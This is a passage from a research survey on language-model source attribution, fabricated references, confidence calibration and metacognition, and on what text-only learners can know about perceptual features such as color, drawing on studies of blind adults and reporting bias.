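Copying a fact into several other documents improved the model's answers without improving its citations. The citations improved only when the model was trained on the same document several times with its sentences reordered. This suggests that more pages about the lighthouse would help a model give the right year but wouldn't help it name the register.

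Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers instead of invented biographies, and added fictional documents that no model had seen. Their simpler method put each document's title, which served as its identifier, at the end of every chunk of its text. Their other method, active indexing, also generated practice material that worked in both directions. Some questions named a document and asked about its contents, and other examples combined facts from several documents and cited each one. The table gives citation precision, the percentage of a model's citations that the researchers' tests accepted, for a model with 7 billion weights and for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had none of this training.

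| Documents | Title at the end | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Fictional documents | 2.4 | 24.4 | not tested |

GPT-4.1's answers about the scientific papers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, yet none of its citations were right. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers could restrict their own model, but not GPT-4.1, to existing titles. They had also generated new titles for web pages without a good one, and GPT-4.1 had no access to those titles. Wikipedia is easier for every model because an article's title is usually the name of its subject, so a model can often guess it.

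Guessing doesn't explain all the improvement. In a separate run on the fictional documents alone, citation precision was 46.7% overall and still 40% for documents with the least helpful titles.

Another test distinguished storing a source from being able to recall it. When the researchers repeated the training text with titles at the end many more times, the model could name the right title in 74.6% of cases after reading a whole document, but in only 6% after a question and its own answer. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%. So a model may have stored a source and still be unable to name it when a user asks. Reynolds's prediction that training loses such particulars does not distinguish failure to store a source from failure to recall it, and the two call for different remedies.

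Active indexing needed 2.75 billion tokens of synthetic text, about seven times as much as the original documents. At the same ratio, the 5.9 trillion tokens used for the largest Olmo 3 pretraining run would need more than 41 trillion synthetic tokens. Citation accuracy was still rising at 16 times the original amount, so better results would take even more synthetic text. Khalifa and colleagues suggest limiting such training to sources that developers consider reliable, such as Wikipedia. But the trained model needs no search when it answers, whereas the search-based system that Huang and colleagues used for comparison took in about 130 times as many tokens per question.

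Even an accurate citation of this kind may name a document that supports the claim but isn't the one the model learned it from. In the invented biographies, each fact normally appeared in only one document, so the two were the same. If a model cites the register for the year 1887, the user has a good place to check the date, but the forum post may have changed the model's weights just as much.

### Tracing an output from outside the model

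OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches a model's training text for long passages that match the model's output word for word, and shows the user the documents that contain them. Because the tool doesn't rely on the model to name a source, every document it shows exists, and the model needs no special training. The tool needs access to the training text, though, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

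OLMoTrace could find the forum post about the lighthouse if a model repeated a sentence from it, even if the model cited the register instead. If the model reworded the fact, the tool might find nothing, although all three documents had contributed. A match shows only that the words occur in the training text, not that the model learned the fact there.

Influence functions more directly address which document the model learned from. They estimate how an output would change if a particular document had counted for more or less in training. But removing any one of the three lighthouse documents might change little, because the model would still learn the year from the other two. When many pages repeat a fact, a model may not be able to accurately name a single document as its source. It could then be more accurate for the model to say that several pages in its training text probably gave the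 year than to cite any one of them.

### Why models fabricate references

Users see the missing link between facts and sources most often in fabricated references, which look like citations of real publications but match none. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models without web search 69 passages from biomedical papers, each with one reference removed, and asked them to supply it. The researchers looked up every title in four indexes of publications and found that 55.4% of the responses were fabrications. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabrications and 31.8% were correct in every detail the researchers checked.

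Individual models fabricated references in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate. It declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses and fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give. Claude Opus 4.6 got every detail right most often, in 54.6% of responses, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 48.1%. The study prompted models for complete references, including an identifier number, so the rates could differ in ordinary conversations. It also didn't check whether the real papers supported the passages, so a response with every detail right could still be a poor citation.

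A model can more easily produce a plausible reference than remember a real one. Suppose a user asks for a study on restoring lighthouses. The model starts with an author, and many surnames would fit. It can then build a title from words common in such titles, and add a journal that publishes on the subject and a recent year. To remember a real reference, it has to produce one particular combination of authors, title, journal and numbers.

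Each added detail also raises the chance of an error. If a reference has six details and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six will be right in only about 53% of references, though nearly all the references could still look right.

When the models in the study by Topaz and colleagues named a real paper with a working identifier, they gave the correct journal 97.1% of the time and the correct year 95.8%, but the correct list of authors only 51.7%. Typically the first author was real and the model had invented the others. Later citations often give only the first author's name, as in "Smith et al.", so a model has more chances to learn it. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), earlier studies found that titles are the most accurate part of real citations and DOIs, the identifier codes of publications,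 the least accurate. A model can work out part of a title from the paper's topic, but not the arbitrary digits in a DOI.

Models remember frequently cited papers more easily. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), GPT-4.1 gave more accurate references for computer science papers with more citations, and above about 1,000 citations its references were almost word for word. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) found that all ten models, most of them small, fabricated more references when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work. When at least three of the models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. Models trained on similar text can remember the same famous paper, but they are less likely to invent the same false one.

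Naser also put 3,030 questions to the models without asking for references, and found no formal citations in the replies. Naser concludes that asking for references causes the fabrication. Such a request does call for a set format, which a model can fill in without remembering anything. But the software that checked the replies counted a citation only if it had at least two features such as an author with a year, a journal name or a DOI, so it would have missed looser attributions such as "researchers at Oxford found", which may be just as false.

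A correct answer does not indicate that the reference given with it is real. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 reached expert-level accuracy on an orthopaedics exam, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented their source. The problem affected right and wrong answers alike. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* found no connection between the accuracy of an answer and the validity of its citations for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. One would expect this if many training documents contain a fact but only a few link it to a source.

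Search helps because the model can copy a reference from its context instead of rebuilding it from its weights. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested ChatGPT's default version, which can search the web, and found that 7.13% of 2,736 references were fabricated and fewer than half were correct in every detail. The questions differed from those in the studies without search, so the difference in rates doesn't measure how much search helps. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) also found that models with web access still fabricate some references.

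Some fabrications end up in the scientific literature. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one nonexistent reference at three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. Later models may train on such papers, but so far models don't seem to be repeating the false references. Of the 69 passages that Topaz and colleagues used, 50 had originally contained a fabricated reference. When the models fabricated a reference for these passages, they generally made up a new one.

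## Does a model's stated confidence reflect where its claim came from?

A model may be able to say how sure it is of a lighthouse's opening date even if it can't name the register the date came from. If models were reliably less sure of what they half remember than of what they have just calculated, users could learn something about a claim's source from the stated confidence alone. But most research on confidence measures how well it matches accuracy, and a model can do well on that measure without distinguishing its sources.

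### What calibration measures

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the claims it makes with 70% confidence, for example, 70% should be true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe the standard measure, the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's claims into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and calculate:

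ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|

N is the total number of claims, nᵢ is the number in bin i, aᵢ is the share of those that are true, and cᵢ is their average confidence. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

Suppose a model makes 100 claims and states 90% confidence in each. It recalled 50 from its weights, and 40 of those (80%) are right. It computed the other 50, and all are right. The 100 claims fall in one bin with 90% accuracy and 90% confidence, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.90 − 0.90| = 0. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is 10 points overconfident in the claims it recalled and 10 points underconfident in those it computed.

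Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that any model can push its ECE toward zero by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence. Two other measures are harder to improve this way. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a claim's stated confidence and its outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The table compares the model above with one that makes the same claims but states 80% confidence in those it recalled and 100% in those it computed.

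| Measure | 90% for every claim | 80% if recalled, 100% if computed |
|---|---|---|
| ECE over all claims | 0 | 0 |
| ECE within each source | 0.10 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The second row shows the problem most clearly, but researchers can fill it in only if they know the source of every claim.

### Asking a model whether it knows

Much of the later work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The Anthropic team studied models with up to 52 billion weights, mostly before any post-training. The largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options in multiple-choice questions.

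For open questions, the team used two other quantities. One was P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when it is shown a question and its own answer and asked whether the answer is true or false. P(True) worked better when the prompt also included several other answers the model had written to the same question, and it was better calibrated when the prompt included worked examples.

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the model's estimate, made before it answers, that it knows the answer. The researchers had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If it was right 20 times, they added the question to a training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then trained the model, with an extra output, to predict the label from the question. They had also tried having the model state a percentage in words, but saw no major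 gains in early experiments.

P(IK) changed with material in the context, although the researchers had trained it only on questions without added material. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Across trivia questions, adding a relevant article raised P(IK) on average, and short articles raised it more than long ones. In math problems, correct hints raised it more than incorrect ones, and hints copied from a different problem lowered it.

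So the model's confidence reflected whether its context contained something useful. That is part of tracking a source, but the score doesn't identify the source. The model could also give a P(IK) of 78% to a question it can usually answer from its weights.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) measures only how hard a question is in general, by comparing two models, A and B, of the same size but trained on different text. On questions that only A answered correctly, P(IK) averaged 46.3% for A and 40.9% for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it averaged 40.8% for A and 47.7% for B. P(IK) therefore partly reflected what each model itself knew, but the differences were small.

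The skill transferred unevenly across tasks. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) separated the arithmetic problems the model could solve from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.69 for writing short programs and 0.61 for completing stories. Calibration outside trivia was often poor, and the models were mostly underconfident. The same P(IK) score can therefore correspond to a different chance of being right for calculations than for recalled facts.

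### What stated confidence follows

Chatbot users see a phrase such as "I'm 90% sure" rather than P(True) or P(IK), and the model writes that phrase like any other text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration results in the public reports on nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none. They also cite evidence that post-training makes calibration worse.

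A model's stated confidence can be less accurate than the probabilities it assigns to its answer tokens. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice exam questions in African languages. The expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. In English, the two errors were about equal.

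Stated confidence also depends on who seems to be asking. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), models answered the same questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. In the neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in either words or numbers, or not at all. When addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms. The calibration of their numerical confidence varied drastically between roles. The audience doesn't affect where a model's knowledge came from, so some of the variation in stated confidence is unrelated to its sources.

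Small models may hardly vary their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistant models with 3 to 9 billion weights report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The same paper summarizes evidence that a model computes its confidence while answering, stores it near the answer and retrieves it when asked. Afendulev and colleagues found that source reports also depended on a stored state left from answering. Confidence and source information are stored in a similar place, but this doesn't show that one contains the other.

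Training can make a model's confidence much more informative about its accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers now read confidence from an added output instead of the models' words.

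They also looked at what the trained confidence was following. For each question, they compared it with two things: the probability the model gave to the right option, and how consistently it would choose the same option, right or wrong. They defined consistency as

1 − H / ln M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's choice, a measure of how evenly its probability is spread. Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of three others, including the right one. Its consistency is about 0.88, but its probability of being right is only 0.01.

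On medical questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions, rather than to whether the model calculated or remembered its answers. The arithmetic questions were very similar, while the medical ones covered new topics. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence followed consistency there too.

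Their result still matters for secondhand knowledge. If a thousand pages repeat a blogger's invented statistic, a model that learned it may give the same false figure every time, and if its confidence follows consistency, that confidence will be high. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors from its internal signals, because a false belief can produce the same signal as a true one. Knowing that the pages all copied one blog would help, but training tends not to keep that kind of information.

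### Confidence by type of knowledge

Researchers often call a model's ability to judge its own knowledge metacognition. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, defines it as monitoring, assessing and regulating one's own cognitive processes, and describes it as unclear whether models have the ability or only mimic it. Several studies have tested whether this ability depends on the kind of knowledge.

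*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, tests this most directly. It lowers models' accuracy in several ways, including using smaller models, partly degrading memory, cutting reasoning short and storing weights less precisely. It also tests models that answer from supplied evidence. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in how overconfident they were. Partial or outdated memory led to much more overconfidence than complete ignorance or answering from evidence.

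This could happen because a model that learned the Eiffel Tower's old height of 324 meters has a definite answer ready, with nothing in that memory to mark it as outdated, while a model that never learned the height has no such answer. If the finding holds widely, a user should discount a confident answer more when it comes from an old memory than when it comes from a document. The user would need to know the source already, because they can't tell it from the stated confidence.

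Supplied evidence does not always restrain a model's confidence, however. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the average confidence of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three conditions: without tools, with tools it was only prompted to use, and after reinforcement learning in how to use them. The comparison covered only questions the model got wrong in all three conditions. On one set of trivia questions, confidence rose from 87.9% without tools to 94.8% after training with web search, and on another it rose from 85.9% to 96.7%. On one set of math problems, confidence fell from 97.1% to 89.0% after training with a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes.

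Search brings in other people's claims, while a code interpreter carries out a computation, so the difference looks like one between testimony and checking. Xuan and colleagues attribute it to search results being noisy, whereas running code gives definite feedback. The subject may also account for part of the difference, because the search questions were all trivia and the code questions were all mathematics. Even with code, the model's confidence in its wrong answers was far too high, at nearly 90%. Search raised the model's accuracy from 15.5% to 43.1% on the first set of trivia questions, but the model expressed even more confidence in its remaining wrong answers than it had without search.

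The two studies may be compatible. Evidence that clearly contains the answer could keep a model's confidence in line with its accuracy, while loosely related search results could make a wrong answer look supported. Testing this would require varying the quality of the evidence while keeping the questions the same.

Other experiments don't ask the model for a percentage. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) used a "Delegate Game", in which a model either answers each question itself or hands it to a simulated teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. The model first sees how the teammate did on earlier questions. If it can tell what it knows, it should hand over the questions it would get wrong.

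Question format seems to explain some of the large difference between reasoning and recall in early results. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, found that 8 of 11 models improved their accuracy on science reasoning questions by delegating, but only 2 did so on factual questions. However, the reasoning questions were multiple choice, and the factual ones called for short answers. The project then swapped the formats. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded once they could see the options, and short answers made the reasoning questions harder to judge.

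In the final study, with 17 models, Ackerman found a weak link between a model's decision to answer and whether it had been right before, with no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions. After controlling for surface features such as question length, the highest correlation was 0.3. The highest correlation was nearly 0.5 when Ackerman compared the decision with the uncertainty in the model's answer probabilities.

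Models also relied on misleading features of the questions. Several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Such a model judges whether a question looks hard instead of checking what it knows. Ackerman expects people to be better at sensing whether they know a fact than whether they can solve a problem, but the study did not include people.

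*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 newer models on 524 questions from six areas. After answering most questions, the model could keep or withdraw its answer. The main measure was how much more often it withdrew wrong answers than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average difference, at 39.4 percentage points, and GPT-5.4's was 27.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 97% of its answers, and its difference was −1.0.

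More accurate models were often worse at this, and the results varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6's difference was 8.3 points on a task about learning rules for invented words and 93.0 on one about comparing magnitudes. But it got 97.7% of the 88 items in the second task right, so the 93.0 figure depends on only two wrong answers. Confirming such large differences between types of knowledge would require many more errors. On eight questions about the limits of its own knowledge, no model scored above 75%.

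### Why a model doesn't know

A model can be unsure for different reasons. The user may have left something out, or the model may lack the knowledge or skill to answer a clear question. A careful person would ask for the missing detail in the first case and look something up in the second. To do the same, a model has to identify where its uncertainty comes from.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UA-Bench, a test of whether models can distinguish uncertainty in a question from their own limits. It has more than 3,500 questions. Some are unanswerable, such as math problems with a missing condition. Others have one correct answer but are very hard without tools. The model must answer, write that the question is uncertain ("data uncertainty") or write that it cannot answer reliably itself ("model uncertainty"). The researchers count a question as beyond a model's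 ability only after that model fails to answer it.

Each model gets an F1 score out of 100 for each kind of uncertainty. F1 combines the share of cases needing a label that the model labels correctly with the share of its labels that are correct. The table gives results for some of the 18 models.

| Model | Facts: data uncertainty | Facts: model uncertainty | Reasoning: data uncertainty | Reasoning: model uncertainty |
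|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct version | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

On factual questions, all of these models were better at recognizing a flawed question than a gap in their own knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash answered the most factual questions correctly of the 18 models, but scored low on admitting its limits there. On reasoning questions, most of the models in the table did better at recognizing their own limits. An exception was the "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba trained to reason at length before answering. It solved slightly more problems than the other version, but scored zero on recognizing its own limits.

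Ren and colleagues suggest that training on hard problems may teach a model to expect a solution, so it attributes its failures to the question. Their manual review includes cases of this. One question asks for the phrase in a joke removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that couldn't answer correctly often called the question vague or unverifiable. Models also made the opposite mistake on a problem about two chocolate makers that omitted a necessary figure. They introduced symbols for the unknown amounts, then attributed their failure to find them to their own limitations.

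The model uncertainty score covers every answerable question that a model failed, so it drops when the model wrongly blames the question and also when it gives a wrong answer without expressing any doubt. A score of zero could come from either or both.

Training improved the scores. The researchers rewrote math problems to make them either too hard or unsolvable, and gave a model one point for a correct answer or the correct uncertainty label. It received no points for admitting its limits on a problem it should have solved, and lost a point for any other mistake. Qwen3-8B's model uncertainty score rose from 18.7 to 60.8 on reasoning questions and from 35.6 to 54.1 on factual questions, although this training used only math problems. Its data uncertainty scores also rose, so the model hadn't simply learned to attribute all uncertainty to its own limits. Ordinary training tends to reward guessing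 instead, for reasons covered in the later discussion of what models tell users.

### A vision model's confidence as testimony

Researchers can weaken the evidence in an image and check whether a model's confidence drops. *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested three models on corrupted images. The models estimated their own uncertainty less accurately as the corruption increased, and they were overconfident in most of the experiments. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) added an "unknown" option to yes-or-no questions about images. Most models rarely chose it, even when the visual evidence was extremely weak or absent.

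*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions about medical images, leaving the images unchanged. Accuracy collapsed across 12 models, but their measured uncertainty hardly changed. The problem also occurs in text models. Kadavath and colleagues had found that their largest text model tended not to choose "none of the above", which made its accuracy and calibration worse.

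*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 paper, argues that calibration is the wrong standard for a model's stated confidence. The paper accepts checking a model's internal probabilities against accuracy, because they resemble measurements. But it treats "I'm 95% sure", said about an image, as perceptual testimony, like a witness's report whose authority depends on what the witness saw. It therefore argues that we should judge the statement partly by the reasons behind it and by how the model responds to counter-evidence.

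The paper proposes three norms. Reasons–confidence linkage means that a model's confidence should fall when its reason for a claim becomes weaker. For example, if a model says a photo shows a heron because the bird has a long neck, it should be less confident when something covers the neck. Defeater-sensitivity means that confidence should also fall if the user provides real evidence against the answer, but not if the user only writes "Are you sure?" Cross-modal coherence means that what the model writes should fit what the image shows.

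As an illustration, the paper tests Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 images. Some images have added noise or hidden parts, and in other cases the user challenges the answer in text or applies pressure without evidence. The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but its confidence stayed near the maximum when images were mildly damaged, even as the evidence it cited became weaker.

High confidence about a slightly noisy image can be justified, as when someone recognizes a friend through a dirty window. The paper reports that Claude was overconfident and says calibration can detect this, but argues that calibration doesn't reveal the mismatch between the model's confidence and its reasons. With 30 images and one model, the test can illustrate that mismatch but not show how common it is.

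Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense do not discuss perceptual testimony, but their position suggests a reply. Researchers can measure calibration now, because it requires only a confidence level and a judgment of whether the answer was right, and most benchmarks already provide the means to get both. They treat the evidence behind an answer as a separate question, which they call attribution, and consider its methods less mature. They also want researchers to test stated confidence in particular, because users rely on it.

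Calling this a category error seems too strong. A weather forecaster's statement that there is a 70% chance of rain is testimony, but we can still check how often it rains after such forecasts. A forecaster with a good record might still give reasons that had nothing to do with the forecast. Viewers could use the record to judge how much to rely on the number, but not whether to believe the explanation.

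Researchers can already bring part of the testimonial standard into calibration. They could show a model the same images at several levels of noise and calculate the ECE at each level. This could expose errors, as separating recalled from computed claims did in the earlier example. It is harder to test whether the reasons a model gives affected its confidence, because a model can describe specific visual details even when it received no image. To test whether the heron's neck mattered, an experimenter would have to cover the neck in one copy of the photo and an equally large patch of background in another, then compare how far the model's confidence fell.

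## How much can be learned from text about colors, sounds and smells?

A model trained only on text can describe a heron's long neck because people have written about herons. Most of what it states about how things look, sound, smell, taste or feel is perception-dependent. Philosophers have long argued about how much of this a person can learn without the relevant sense, and psychologists have tested it with people who were born blind. Their work helps in judging whether a model is right if it tells a user "I can't know what color a flamingo is" or "I know what a flamingo looks like."

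### Knowing about red and seeing red

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell distinguished knowledge by acquaintance from knowledge by description. We are acquainted with whatever we are directly aware of, such as the color we see when we look at a table. We know something by description when we know it only as the thing that fits a certain phrase. Most people know Bismarck only through phrases such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire", but they can still know a great deal about him.

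Russell also held that we can understand a statement only if it is made up entirely of things we are acquainted with. A person who has never smelled durian can understand "it smells like rotten onions" because they have smelled onions. A model trained only on text has never smelled anything, so by Russell's principle it might not understand the sentence at all. The sentence could still be true, and it would still have come from someone who smelled the fruit and described it.

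In "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982), Frank Jackson imagines Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television she has learned every physical fact about color vision. Jackson argued that when she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical. Some philosophers reply that Mary gains an ability, such as imagining red, rather than a fact. Others hold that she only comes to know an old fact in a new way. Jackson later gave up his conclusion.

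Everyone in this debate can accept that Mary knew ripe tomatoes are red before she left her room. A model that gives the color of tomatoes is therefore not claiming the kind of knowledge she lacked. But the story doesn't show that ordinary text contains every fact about color, because Jackson stipulates that Mary knows them all. She has also been able to see all her life, though only in black, white and gray. Experiments are needed to find out how much a learner can get from real text without any sight.

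### What people born blind know about animals

John Locke thought that a blind person could learn the shape of a statue from a description but not its color, because touch had taught them about shape. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested ideas like this. They asked 20 adults who were blind from birth and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by color. They then correlated how often the two groups put each pair of animals in the same pile. A correlation of 1 would mean that the groups' sortings matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

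| | Shape | Skin texture | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between blind and sighted groups | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| How easily sighted people put it into words (higher is easier) | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on color, the feature that sighted people described most briefly and consistently. One would expect the opposite if blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are gray". Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings, but not that it is black.

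The participants' mistakes fit this account. Half of the blind participants answered that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe was shaped least like the other two, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, replied that the researchers had dismissed language too quickly. They used simple algorithms that had no mechanism for reasoning and learned about words by predicting nearby words. From text alone, the algorithms partly reproduced both groups' judgments of which animals were alike in shape, texture and color, though the match was again much weaker for color than for shape. The algorithms also learned which animals are related, so the categories that blind people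 reason from could come from patterns in language.

Kim and colleagues replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019) that they were asking how people learn from language and had never meant to rule it out. They pointed out that blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than either group agreed with the algorithm, which also made mistakes no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish.

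In another reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) questioned whether sighted people mention animals' usual colors. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the same 30 animals. For 23 of them, the most common color was not the typical one. "White elephant", for instance, was more common than "gray elephant". Only a quarter of all the color descriptions gave the typical color. Blind people could therefore be learning from descriptions and getting color wrong because the descriptions are misleading. Subtitles are only a rough guide to what blind people hear, but the result removes the main reason for thinking that blind people learn little from descriptions.

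Blind people learn some things about color very well. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many associate red with hot and blue with cold, much as sighted people do. A preregistered study, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, found that blind and sighted people share a great deal of knowledge but differ in the details, especially about animals.

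The difference between description and inference also affects whether a model reports its sources accurately. If a model has only inferred from other mammals that a little-known species has fur, the model would be wrong to say "People describe it as furry," even if the animal is furry. It could accurately say "It's probably furry, since most land mammals are."

### Green bananas

People seldom mention what everyone already knows, a tendency called reporting bias, so text can give a distorted picture of the world even when every sentence is true. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, measured this bias for the colors of 521 common objects. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana". Writers named a color in about 20% of mentions of objects that can be any color, such as cars, but in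 fewer than 6% of mentions of objects with one typical color, such as carrots.

To estimate the real colors of these objects, the researchers asked online workers to rate how often each object has each of 11 colors. They then had language models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". The models, tiny by current standards, did no better than counting color words in books. Models that had also learned from images were less affected by the bias, though not free of it.

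Larger models produced a different result within a year. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave the same test to models with up to 540 billion weights. For objects with one typical color, the table shows the share whose color each method named correctly. The prompts for GPT-3 and PaLM, an early Google model, included five worked examples.

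| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Counting color words in books | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa (335 million weights) | 42.9% |
| GPT-3 (about 175 billion) | 82.3% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 80.8% |

The models' rankings of the colors also became more like people's rankings than like the counts. Liu and colleagues suggest that a large model may have memorized a longer passage describing the object, or may have learned that "most bananas" calls for a different color than "this banana". Someone who writes "the banana was still green" also implies that bananas are usually another color, and learning to use that implication could help a model predict text.

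Reporting bias does not stop a text-trained model from learning that bananas are yellow. But the test used common objects and accepted one color word for each, and a model may do worse where there is less text to make up for what people leave out. Training on images doesn't automatically solve the problem, because people also leave things out of captions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines whether caption writers include such information only when specifically told to.

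### How closely models match people's judgments

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made the fullest comparison across the senses in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 rate about 4,400 English words that people had already rated in two published datasets. In one, 829 people rated qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine each word was. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what each word refers to through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body.

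People had rated to what extent "you" experience something, but when the models were asked the same question, they kept replying that they had no biological body and couldn't. The researchers then asked to what extent "human beings" experience it, and the models gave ratings. Answering the new question requires knowledge of what other people experience, which a text-trained model can have.

The team judged the models' ratings by checking whether a model agreed with one person as closely as two people agreed with each other. For pleasantness and the other qualities without a direct link to the senses, 16 of 28 comparisons showed no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed among themselves. This was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

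The next table breaks down the results for the senses, showing how many standard deviations each model fell short of the agreement between two people. A negative number means the model agreed with people better than they agreed with each other.

| Sense | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 2.79 | 5.46 | 0.05 | 5.03 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 4.85 | 0.30 | 4.22 |
| Sensations inside the body | 1.84 | 3.46 | 0.11 | 4.06 |
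| Hearing | 1.49 | 3.44 | 1.11 | 4.16 |
| Vision | 1.44 | 2.10 | −0.47 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | 3.98 | −0.43 | 3.84 |

Xu and colleagues class GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 as text-only, and both did worst on taste and smell. Part of the reason may be that people agree especially well about which things they taste and smell, which would set a higher standard for the models. The ratings also cover only how strongly people experience something through each sense, so a model can get full marks for "durian" by giving it a high smell rating, without any knowledge of what durian smells like.

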